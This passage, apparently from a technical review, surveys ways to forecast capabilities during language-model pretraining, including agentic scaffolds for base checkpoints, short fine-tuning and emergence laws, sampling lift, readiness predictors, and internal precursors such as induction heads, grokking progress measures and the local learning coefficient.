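Qin and colleagues also used ASAP to follow their own model through training. The model had 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for each token. They tested nine checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, including one from two thirds of the way through each of the first four stages. This let them measure progress over the last third of a stage, when the type of data and the passage length stayed the same.

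| Stage | What was new | Passage length in tokens | Pass@1 at the end | ASAP gain in the last third | Ordinary benchmark gain in the last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General pretraining | 8,000 | – | 2.23 points | 0.25 points |
| 2 | Falling learning rate, questions and instructions | 8,000 | 10.15% | 0.73 | 2.31 |
| 3 | Agent runs and longer passages | 32,000 | 27.30% | 4.35 | 0.09 |
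| 4 | Longer passages | 128,000 | 29.95% | 1.10 | −0.13 |
| 5 | Longer passages | 256,000 | 30.65% | – | – |

The ordinary score averages benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. During the last third of stage 3 it barely changed, while the share of faults repaired at the first attempt rose from 22.95% to 27.30%. A developer that watched only the average would have missed this improvement. In stage 2 the ordinary score rose more, probably because the new data resembled ordinary benchmark questions.

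Each checkpoint made 4,000 attempts. At a success rate near 30%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of at most 1 point from chance variation. The gains in stages 1 and 3 are therefore probably real, but the 1.10 points in stage 4 could be luck. Points on the two tests are also not directly comparable, because an average over many benchmarks may vary so little by chance that a rise of 0.25 points is meaningful.

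The runs also showed which parts of the work the model had learned. The share of valid tool calls rose from 80% at the end of stage 1 to 97% at the end of stage 2. By then the model could operate the scaffold, but only 36% of its runs produced a patch (a set of code changes) that could be applied to the software, and only 10% repaired the fault. By the end of stage 3, 64% of runs produced a usable patch. The model edited source files on its own in 43% of runs and tested its work in 66%. Repetitive loops also became much less common.

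Valid tool calls came first, followed by most of the improvement in editing, testing and solving. A developer could track these partial skills to get a warning before the success rate rises. But only one model was tested, and its skills appeared in the same order as its training data, with instructions in stage 2 and agent runs in stage 3. A developer that mixed both kinds of data from the start might see the skills appear together.

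### Base models compared with their post-trained versions

Qin and colleagues compared two base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The post-trained versions were more persistent, and much more likely to edit their code again after a failed test and to submit a solution.

| Share of runs | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
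| Repaired the fault | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Made a valid source edit | 70% | 79% | 62% | 96% |
| Tested the work | 86% | 97% | 77% | nearly 100% |
| Edited again after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Submitted explicitly | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Produced no patch | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

The two base models had different weaknesses. In a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen's base model produced patches more often, but only 44% of them worked, compared with 63% of MiMo's. The MiMo model more often kept exploring without ever making an edit.

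The gaps in the table don't measure the effect of post-training, because the base models had the opening steps and the hints, while the post-trained models used the original scaffold. That scaffold may also have lowered the post-trained Qwen model's score, since Yu and colleagues list it as 69% on the same benchmark, not 49%.

Even so, much of the ability was present before post-training. Qwen's base model repaired 56% of the faults within eight attempts, more than the post-trained version repaired on its first attempt in this comparison.

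### How much of the score comes from the setup?

The jump in stage 3 has at least two possible causes. The model began to train on agent runs, and its training passages became four times as long. Earlier passages were only 8,000 tokens long, so the team had to stretch the model's context window artificially to test it on longer runs. The earlier scores may have been low partly because the model lost track of long runs.

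A comparison in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* suggests that the agent runs had an effect separate from that of passage length. NVIDIA mid-trained two copies of a model on 100 billion tokens each, in passages of the same length, but included agent runs for only one copy. After identical fine-tuning, the copy trained on agent runs repaired 63.5% of the SWE-bench faults, the other copy 60.5%, and the model without mid-training 59.7%. Qin and colleagues would have to introduce the changes separately to find out how much each contributed to the stage 3 jump.

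Models could also have memorized some of the repairs. SWE-bench Verified has been public since 2024, and Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory. Qin and colleagues checked for a different shortcut, looking up the answer online, and found apparent attempts in only 0.07% of 24,000 runs.

They also tested how much the opening steps and the text format affected the score, using 100 tasks with three runs of each:

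| Setup | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5-Base, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: three opening steps, Markdown and XML | 33% | 42% |
| One opening step | 28% | 32% |
| No opening steps | 24% | 28% |
| XML only | 27% | 38% |
| Markdown only | 22% | 31% |
| JSON only | 4% | 15% |

The three opening steps added 9 points for one model and 14 for the other, so an ASAP score measures how well a model does with a little help. But both models repaired about a quarter of the faults without it. Taking the steps from a different model's runs changed the scores by at most 3 points. The team didn't use more than three steps because some longer openings revealed parts of the solution.

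The format mattered even more. JSON is a strict data format in which a missing bracket or quotation mark can make a whole command unreadable. Switching from JSON to the mixture of Markdown and XML raised the Qwen model's score from 4% to 33% with the same weights.

### What a low score can mean

If the developer had tested the Qwen model only in JSON, it might have concluded that the model could barely repair software. With one attempt at each of 30 randomly chosen tasks, the model would have had about a 27% chance of solving none.

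Faults in the testing system can have the same effect. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a model scored zero because the server was overloaded, then 35% when they ran the test again properly. The failed requests had looked like wrong answers.

Post-training doesn't remove the sensitivity to format. In NVIDIA's mid-training study, a model without mid-training scored between 42% and 60% on SWE-bench Verified after full fine-tuning, depending on which of six scaffolds it used. A tester can check for this by repeating the same tasks with a different interface, as *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) does in 16 environments.

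The share of valid commands helps explain a low score. If many commands are malformed, the score is weak evidence about the underlying skill, and the tester should try another format. If nearly all are valid and the model still fails, a lack of skill is more likely. At the end of stage 2, for example, 97% of the tool calls from Qin and colleagues' model were valid, so formatting errors probably weren't the main reason it repaired only 10% of the faults. The same model repaired 27% by the end of stage 3.

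## Can short fine-tuning of a checkpoint forecast what the finished model will do?

Testers can adapt the scaffold around a base model without changing its weights. They can also change the weights slightly by fine-tuning a copy of a checkpoint on a small set of examples, then test the copy while the main run continues. The copy's score is a better estimate of what the checkpoint could do after post-training than the untouched base model's score.

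A fine-tuned checkpoint may solve school math problems because pretraining had almost taught it how, or because the fine-tuning examples taught it. Testers can't fully separate these two causes, but they can fine-tune every checkpoint on the same examples, with the same number of passes and the same settings. If the score then rises from one checkpoint to the next, the likely cause is the pretraining in between.

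### Bringing an ability forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether a developer whose models all score at chance on a task can predict when a later model will do better. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, and four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With ordinary prompting, the smallest model stayed at or near chance on all four tasks throughout its training, while the two larger models began to succeed before their training ended.

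The team then fine-tuned the checkpoints on each task. As before, scores stayed flat at first and then climbed as pretraining loss fell, but the climb began at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. With more fine-tuning examples, it began at a still higher loss. Models of different sizes shifted by the same amount when their losses were equal, so the team could use many checkpoints from one run instead of training many models.

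They described the pattern with two formulas. The first gives the score of a checkpoint whose pretraining loss is L:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is roughly the score from guessing, A sets how fast the score climbs, and E is the loss at which the climb begins. The second formula, which the team calls an emergence law, gives E for a copy fine-tuned on D examples:

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

The team found the constants k, α and C by fitting both formulas to the fine-tuned scores. To forecast when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

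Suppose α is 1, and copies fine-tuned on 5,000 examples begin to succeed at a loss of 2.1, while copies fine-tuned on 500 begin at 2.0. Each tenfold cut in data then lowers the loss at which copies begin to succeed by 0.1. Two more cuts leave five examples, about as many as fit in a prompt, so the developer would forecast that the ability will appear at a loss of 1.8. They can use a scaling law to estimate when the run will reach that loss.

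Snell and colleagues fitted the law to the smallest model only and checked it against the other two. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared, which was their standard for success. This standard is loose because a small change in loss can correspond to a large change in model size. In another of their forecasts, for Meta's Llama 2 models, a drop of 0.15 nats corresponded to growing the model from 70 billion to 325 billion weights.

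### How much warning the forecasts gave

To find out how early the method worked, the team fitted the law without the later checkpoints. They compared the compute behind the earliest successful forecast with the compute behind the first checkpoint that showed the ability. The table applies the resulting ratios to a hypothetical 100-day run in which compute accumulates at a constant rate and the ability appears on day 80.

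| Task | Lead in compute | Day of the earliest good forecast | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 19 | 61 days |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 21 | 59 days |
| CoLA | 2.3 times | 35 | 45 days |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 42 | 38 days |

This would be plenty of time to strengthen security or change the data, but the figures are a best case. The team could pick out the earliest good forecast only because it already knew the actual result. On GSM8K, a forecast made with more data than the earliest good one narrowly failed, and some forecasts from very early checkpoints were far off, so a developer in the middle of a run wouldn't know which forecasts to trust.

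All four abilities eventually appeared, so the experiment can't show how often the method gives false alarms. A fair test would include tasks that the larger models never learned.

The team also tried a harder task, the APPS programming benchmark. The largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of the problems, and the team used the law to forecast that the ability would appear in a model with about 325 billion weights, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large, so the forecast remains unchecked.

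OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding ability from much further ahead, but the emergence law covers abilities that prompting doesn't reveal at all. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning makes an ability appear earlier. It may bring out an ability already in the weights, or it may speed up learning that pretraining would have completed later.

### What fine-tuned checkpoints have shown since

Later work has mostly used fine-tuned checkpoints to guide ordinary training. *ZGCM-1* (September 2026), a report from the ZGCM Team at Zhongguancun Academy, describes an open model with 7 billion weights. The team pretrained it on about 4.2 trillion tokens of general text, followed by 0.6 trillion in mid-training. The team fine-tuned checkpoints from both stages on the same examples and gave them the same tests.

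| Test, after short fine-tuning | End of general pretraining | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.83% | 74.12% |
| HumanEval+ (short programming tasks) | 43.29% | 73.78% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 29.57% | 72.64% |
| MMLU | 44.17% | 72.63% |

MATH-500 scores roughly doubled during mid-training, which supplied an eighth of the tokens. This stage included a good deal of mathematics, worked reasoning and instructions, so it already covered much of what the fine-tuning taught. Some of the rise may therefore come from easier fine-tuning rather than better mathematical ability.

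The team also fine-tuned the last checkpoint for three epochs (complete passes through the examples) and the others for only two. Some of the last checkpoint's gain over the previous one, taken 77% of the way through mid-training, may come from the extra epoch. Fine-tuning the earlier checkpoint for a third epoch would show how much.

Short fine-tuning can also lower a score. Near the end of general pretraining, the ZGCM-1 base model averaged 59.5% on a sample of MMLU questions when tested directly, about 15 points more than the fine-tuned copy. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but a safety team would benefit from running both and keeping the higher result.

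Zhao, Chang and colleagues (*MobileLLM-R2*, 2026) applied much heavier fine-tuning to five checkpoints of a Meta model with 2.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned each checkpoint in two stages, first on 2.4 million examples and then on 8.8 million. In the table below, BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model uses software tools correctly, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

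| Checkpoint | MATH-500, base model | MATH-500, fine-tuned | LiveCodeBench, fine-tuned | BFCL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200,000 | 22.4% | 85.4% | 21.9% | 39.7% |
| Step 400,000 | 28.4% | 84.8% | 26.8% | 41.1% |
| Step 600,000, end of general pretraining | 31.6% | 87.6% | 27.9% | 46.8% |
| First phase of mid-training | 37.2% | 90.2% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| Second phase of mid-training | 45.0% | 90.2% | 38.6% | 48.1% |

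A third of the way through general pretraining, the base model solved 22% of the MATH-500 problems and its fine-tuned copy solved 85%. The base model's score badly underestimates what the checkpoint could do in the hands of a thief with the resources to fine-tune it. But after this much fine-tuning, MATH-500 is less useful for measuring progress in pretraining, because the first and last checkpoints differ by only 5 points. Their scores still differ clearly on LiveCodeBench, which is harder for this model.

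### Sampling lift

Fine-tuning every checkpoint takes work, so Zhao and colleagues looked for signs in the base model that would predict the result. One is the sampling lift (pass@k minus pass@1), which is how much the success rate rises when the model gets k attempts instead of one. They used k = 16.

Suppose a checkpoint has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@16 of 55%, a sampling lift of 35 points. If the scores later reach 40% and 58%, the lift falls to 18 points. The model has become more reliable but can solve few additional problems. On the problems it can solve within 16 attempts, its average success rate per attempt has risen from about 36% (20/55) to about 69% (40/58). This leaves less room for improvement from post-training that mainly makes occasional successes reliable.

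In the Meta run, pass@1 kept rising late in pretraining while pass@16 leveled off or fell. The gains from post-training shrank over the same period.

The lift is hard to interpret without its two components, because it is zero both for a model that solves nothing and for one that solves everything. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a study of robot control, gives the measure some support. It found that among checkpoints with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k at large k did better after reinforcement learning. This did not hold for much earlier checkpoints with lower pass@1, where the ranking could depend on the task and on the amount of further training.

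*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some link between how a checkpoint performs after short fine-tuning and what the finished model will do. Sampling many answers and keeping the best can work only if the model is likely enough to produce a good answer that one appears in the sample. It is less clear how likely good answers must be for reinforcement learning to work.

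A small experiment shows that a checkpoint with a pass@k of zero can still learn a task through reinforcement learning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested six differently trained versions of each of three small models, for a total of 18 checkpoints. The puzzles combined two operations on a string of five digits, rotating it and adding three to its first digit. Nine checkpoints solved at least one of 150 test puzzles within 64 attempts, and all nine improved after reinforcement learning. The other nine solved none. After reinforcement learning, eight of these were still at zero, but one version of Google's Gemma model solved 48% of the puzzles on the first attempt.

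Qu found the explanation in the training logs. Before reinforcement learning, this version had solved 6 of 2,000 training puzzles at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, a test of 150 puzzles has about a 64% chance of finding no successes, while a test of 1,000 would have had about a 5% chance. A result of zero on a small test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even with many attempts at each task.

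The lift also predicted the gain poorly. One Gemma checkpoint with a lift of under 9 points gained 43 points at the first attempt, while a Qwen checkpoint with a lift of 14 gained 24. The tests used artificial puzzles and very small models, so the figures may not carry over to natural tasks.

### The readiness predictor

Zhao and colleagues combined sampling lift with ordinary test scores in what they call a readiness predictor. They took a checkpoint every 50,000 steps, scored it on 20 benchmarks in knowledge, science, common sense, mathematics, reasoning and code, and measured its lift. They then gave each checkpoint the same post-training and recorded its BFCL score. The predictor estimates that score from the earlier measurements:

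predicted BFCL score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + w₂₁ × lift

The x values are the benchmark scores, and each w is a weight that the team fitted by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the formula less likely to fit noise in a small dataset.

The team fitted the predictor to only nine checkpoints, one every 50,000 steps before step 500,000. With 21 inputs and so few checkpoints, ordinary regression could fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them useless for forecasting. The penalty leads to a moderate solution, but it can't make up for the lack of data.

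The team then froze the weights and applied the predictor to later checkpoints, whose post-training scores it had not used. The predictions tracked the measured scores. This is a proper test because the team fixed the formula first, but a run of 600,000 steps has only three such checkpoints. Scores also tend to change slowly late in a run, so simply predicting no change might have come close too.

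The four code benchmarks made up 38% of the total weight, more than any other group. The team suggests that writing code resembles using tools, since both require exact commands that a computer can run. The weights reflect which scores were correlated in this run, and a different model or data mixture could produce quite different weights.

Meta wanted to know when further pretraining would stop improving the model, so it watched for the predicted score to level off. A safety team would instead watch for a sharp rise. The predictor might detect one if the new ability depended on skills that the 20 benchmarks measure. It would probably miss an ability that depended on something else, and a straight-line formula fitted to a period of steady progress cannot predict a sudden jump.

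### What fine-tuning costs, and whether cheaper tests can replace it

The extra compute depends almost entirely on how much fine-tuning each checkpoint gets. Fine-tuning one checkpoint on a billion tokens would add about 0.006% to the training of the largest K2-Horizon model, while a fine-tuning stage as long as the K2 Team's own would add about 2%. Repeating that stage at 12 checkpoints would add 23%, and repeating it at all 90 or so milestones of general pretraining would take more compute than the pretraining itself.

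Fitting the emergence law takes many fine-tuning runs, because each of many checkpoints must be fine-tuned on several amounts of data for every task. Most of these runs can be short. The most valuable evidence came from the smallest useful datasets, which often had only a few hundred examples.

Most of the work in using a readiness predictor comes at the start, because the developer has to post-train the first checkpoints to fit it. These checkpoints should preferably come from an earlier run with similar data, since otherwise the predictor won't be ready until late in the current run. Once the developer has fitted the predictor, each new checkpoint needs only the benchmarks and 16 attempts at each generation task.

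Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, tested a way to forecast post-trained performance without fine-tuning. For each question, one AI model wrote two answers of similar length, one that met every criterion on a list and one that broke one to five of them. A second model checked both. The researchers then measured how often a base model gave the better answer a higher probability. Across base models with 4 billion to a trillion weights, this measure correlated at about 0.9 with the scores of the post-trained versions.

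Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) had much less success in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*. They made 50 variants of a billion-parameter model by changing its training objective or data, then tried to predict which of two variants would do better after fine-tuning. Choosing the variant with lower perplexity was right for only 33% to 38% of pairs, worse than chance. Some variants had learned to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, which may have hurt their perplexity more than their usefulness. A classifier that combined five measurements was right about 75% of the time.

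The two results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, while Zeng and colleagues compared models of the same size and found that predictions became less reliable as the gap between two models narrowed. Neighboring checkpoints of a single run usually differ little, so Zeng and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to them.

Fine-tuning also seems to reveal information that tests of the base model miss. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to predict which problems a model would get better at after a new post-training run. For one base model, the gains of a single existing post-trained version correlated at 0.37 with the new run's gains, compared with 0.28 for the best measurement of the base model. For another base model, the figures were 0.28 and 0.16. These correlations are all low, but a developer that has post-trained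 even one copy would have a better idea of which problems to watch.

### Dependence on one post-training recipe

The ZGCM Team fine-tuned one checkpoint on three versions of its fine-tuning data, each filtered with different strictness. With a stricter filter instead of the minimal one, the HumanEval+ score fell from 74% to 65%, while the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 58% to 65%. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so chance may account for some of the drop. But a developer that changed its fine-tuning data halfway through a run could easily mistake a higher score caused by the new data for a new ability.

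A short fine-tuning test is also a poor predictor of the finished model's score. The last ZGCM-1 checkpoint scored 74% on MATH-500 after three epochs of fine-tuning, while the released model, which was fine-tuned for much longer, scored 97%. A developer can use the short test to follow a trend and set a lower bound, but needs results from earlier models to forecast the final score.

The forecast is weaker still when reinforcement learning follows. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) challenges the common assumption that a model that scores better after fine-tuning will be better after reinforcement learning. In Qu's account of that work, high scores after fine-tuning could be followed by worse final results, and pass@k at large k and the loss on unseen examples predicted those results better.

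Some researchers have therefore used reinforcement learning as the short test. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from that run. At the checkpoint after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The base model's pass@k generally rose along with the score after reinforcement learning, which supports using repeated attempts as a first check that needs little compute.

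At checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some reinforcement learning runs failed to improve the model at all, while others that differed only in random seed succeeded. If half the seeds fail, a developer that tries one has a 50% chance of missing the ability, and trying four reduces that to about 6%. The best method also varied. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning compared less favorably with fine-tuning than it did on GSM8K, until the team added more mathematics to the pretraining data. A safety team would therefore have to try more than one method and take the best score.

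### When more pretraining lowers the fine-tuned score

Longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, which makes a series of checkpoints harder to interpret. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* when they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It performed roughly as well as the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion.

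This seems to happen because longer pretraining makes the weights more fragile. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to small models, those pretrained longer lost more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its fragility grows, so the fine-tuned model improves too. Later, the damage from fine-tuning outweighs the knowledge gained from more pretraining.

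The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, which could have confounded the comparison. The team therefore trained separate small models with 15 to 90 million weights, lowering the learning rate to zero in each, and still found the effect.

In an early-warning test, a falling score after fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has lost an ability. Using one learning rate for every checkpoint may make the comparison unfair by damaging later checkpoints more. A tester can try several learning rates at each checkpoint and keep the best result. This often helped in the experiments with small models, although a very low rate sometimes kept the model from learning the new task properly.

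The problem may be less serious for large models. Springer and colleagues did not see it in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. It appeared in OLMo-1B at around 2,500 tokens per weight. If this ratio is what matters, the largest K2-Horizon model is well below that level, with about 45 tokens per weight, or 740 per active weight. But the ratio may not be the right measure for a model of that size and design.

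### Dangerous abilities

None of these studies reports testing the method on a dangerous ability. Snell and colleagues cite deception, biological risks and malicious software as reasons to want forecasts, but they tested their method on exam questions, school mathematics, grammar and programming.

Dangerous knowledge would be the easiest capability to start with. A developer could fine-tune checkpoints on some of the biology questions in WMDP and test them on the rest, much as Snell and colleagues did with MMLU, which has no training set of its own. The developer would also need questions on other subjects for comparison, because the fine-tuned checkpoints might mainly learn how to answer multiple-choice questions.

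Cyberattacks and other agent tasks would be harder to forecast this way. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may bring out less of a model's ability when a task combines many skills. The developer would also need worked examples of attacks, and each successful test would produce a copy more dangerous than the original checkpoint. The developer would have to protect these copies at least as well as the main model until deleting them.

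Fine-tuning a checkpoint could be a useful test even if its forecasts are poor. If a few hundred examples are enough to make today's checkpoint dangerous, anyone who steals it can make it dangerous the same way, so the developer has a reason to improve security before the run continues.

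## Can changes inside the network give warning before an ability shows in behaviour?

The methods described so far judge a checkpoint by the text it produces or the probabilities it assigns to text, except for the activation probes that predict benchmark scores. Researchers can also examine the network for a precursor, a change that comes before an ability appears in behavior. If an ability depends on several parts that form one after another, the earliest parts may be in place while the model still fails every test of that ability. Researchers understand this process best for a very simple ability, continuing a pattern from earlier in the same text.

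### Induction heads

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pass information between tokens. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then mixes information from them in proportion to the weights.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head puts most of its attention weight on "Dursley", the token that followed "Mrs" last time, which makes the model more likely to predict it. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training.

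The induction head has to find the token that came after "Mrs", but nothing in "Dursley" itself shows what came before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before the current one, so the position of "Dursley" also holds a record of "Mrs". The induction head can then match the new "Mrs" with that record. Because the induction head uses the earlier head's output, an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

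Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a longer context helped by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump. Some predictions got worse. For example, after "Mrs Dursley" had appeared twice, a model now predicted "Dursley" where the text introduced Mrs Potter.

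To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the team changed the architecture so that a single head could use information about the previous token directly. One-layer models then gained the ability, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models gained it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models took away almost all the benefit of a longer context. The evidence for large models is weaker, because the team had only about 15 checkpoints of each and did not remove their induction heads.

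The heads form so early that a developer could easily miss the change. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before they appear depends mainly on the batch size B (passages per step) and the context size C (tokens per passage):

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion weights, made no significant difference to when the heads formed. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 4,000 passages of 8,000 tokens at each step, so the equation gives about 100 steps, or a little over 3 billion tokens, for the heads to form. This estimate is rough because the steps were more than ten times larger than any that Aoyama and colleagues studied. But the K2 Team saved checkpoints about 250 steps apart, so the heads had probably formed before the first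 checkpoint.

The effect of context length depends on the task. In natural text, longer passages made induction heads form earlier, probably because each training step then contained more tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler artificial task and found that the time until a head emerged grew with the square of the context length.

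### Grokking and progress measures

An ability can also build up for a long time while test scores stay flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to tell whether a few secret positions in a string of random bits held an even or odd number of 1s. With three secret positions out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a network that uses only two of the right positions does no better than guessing.

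The error stayed flat for most of training and then fell sharply. If the network had been searching at random, some runs would have succeeded early, but none of a million did. The weights also moved steadily away from their starting values during the plateau. Barak and colleagues call a quantity like this distance a "progress measure", meaning a number that can be computed from the state of the network and used to predict how soon it will succeed.

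Grokking is a similar delay, in which a network memorizes its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon got all the training pairs right, but did badly on the other pairs until about epoch 10,000. Accuracy on the unseen pairs then rose to nearly 100%.

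The team worked out how a finished network did the sum. It turned the numbers a and b into rotations around a circle, combined the rotations, and scored each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network added the scores for five values of k, which made the right answer stand out.

Nanda and colleagues then went back through training with two progress measures. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the output from these five frequencies is kept, and "excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples when that output is removed. The network mostly memorized until epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to rely on the circle method. The ordinary training and test losses hardly moved during this period. The test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch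 9,400, as weight decay, a constant pull on the weights toward zero, removed what the network had memorized.

In hindsight, that is about 8,000 epochs of warning. But the team knew which five frequencies to track only because it had already studied the finished network, and it could not predict when the test loss would drop. The delay disappeared with enough training data, which makes it doubtful how far the result applies to pretraining, where a model usually sees each text about once.

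Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the same delay in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer contains many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few. For some groups of training texts, the loss leveled off well before scores on related questions rose, and the delay was longer for harder material. During this delay, different texts began to take more similar routes through the experts. Measures of these routes need almost no extra computing and correlated strongly with benchmark scores after short fine-tuning.

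This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from ten checkpoints of one run, and any two quantities that rise over a run will correlate. Li and colleagues also counted a text as memorized only if its loss stayed close to its loss at the final checkpoint. A developer in the middle of a run doesn't have that checkpoint and would need a different definition of memorization.

### The local learning coefficient

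Restricted loss is useful only to someone who already understands the mechanism. The local learning coefficient doesn't require this. It measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Take all the weight settings near a trained network whose loss is at most ε higher than the network's own, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula also has a logarithmic factor.) Suppose a network has only two weights, x and y. If its loss is x² + y², the low-loss region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If its loss is x² and y makes no difference, the region is a strip with an area proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A lower coefficient therefore means a simpler network, in which fewer of the exact weight values matter. Researchers estimate it by letting the weights wander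 near those of a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient leveled off, then checked what the model had learned in each stage.

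| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common short phrases and uses the position of tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads develop, and longer contexts begin to help |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The boundaries between stages were not visible in the loss, but the team found that most of them coincided with real changes in the model. Previous-token heads began to develop about 2,000 steps before induction heads. Even earlier, in the second stage, the heads that would later work together began to exchange information.

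A developer could use the coefficient to notice that something in the model was changing, but would still have to find out what. A levelling-off in the curve is also easier to see once later checkpoints are available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the evidence for the coefficient is largely retrospective and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. The review also describes a version for single attention heads, which revealed a previously unknown group of heads that handle common word combinations. That version takes a lot of computation, and researchers have tried it only on toy models.

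### Howe's forecasts

Howe tried to use the previous-token head to forecast when a model would learn to continue repeated text, and to measure the rate of false alarms. The experiment used 45 small transformers and an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and some passages repeated. Thirty of the models had two layers and differed only in their random seeds. Howe built the other 15 so that they could not learn to continue repeated text.

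The alarm went off when an attention head in the first layer reached a previous-token score of 0.10. This score measures how much of its attention the head puts on the token just before. Howe counted the ability as present when the model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats in two evaluations in a row.

All 30 ordinary models gained the ability, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977), 825 to 1,125 steps ahead. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to the point where the ability appeared. The best loss threshold had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps too late. A rank correlation without a lead time can therefore be misleading, because a rule can order the runs perfectly by detecting the ability as it arrives.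 The slight improvement in copying before the main jump did not predict the timing (correlation −0.03).

The 30 runs were so similar that always guessing step 6,525, the middle of the range, would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. The alarm was still considerably more accurate. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a margin of error that should cover 90% of cases, which gave a window 300 steps wide. In all 15 of the other runs, the ability appeared within the window.

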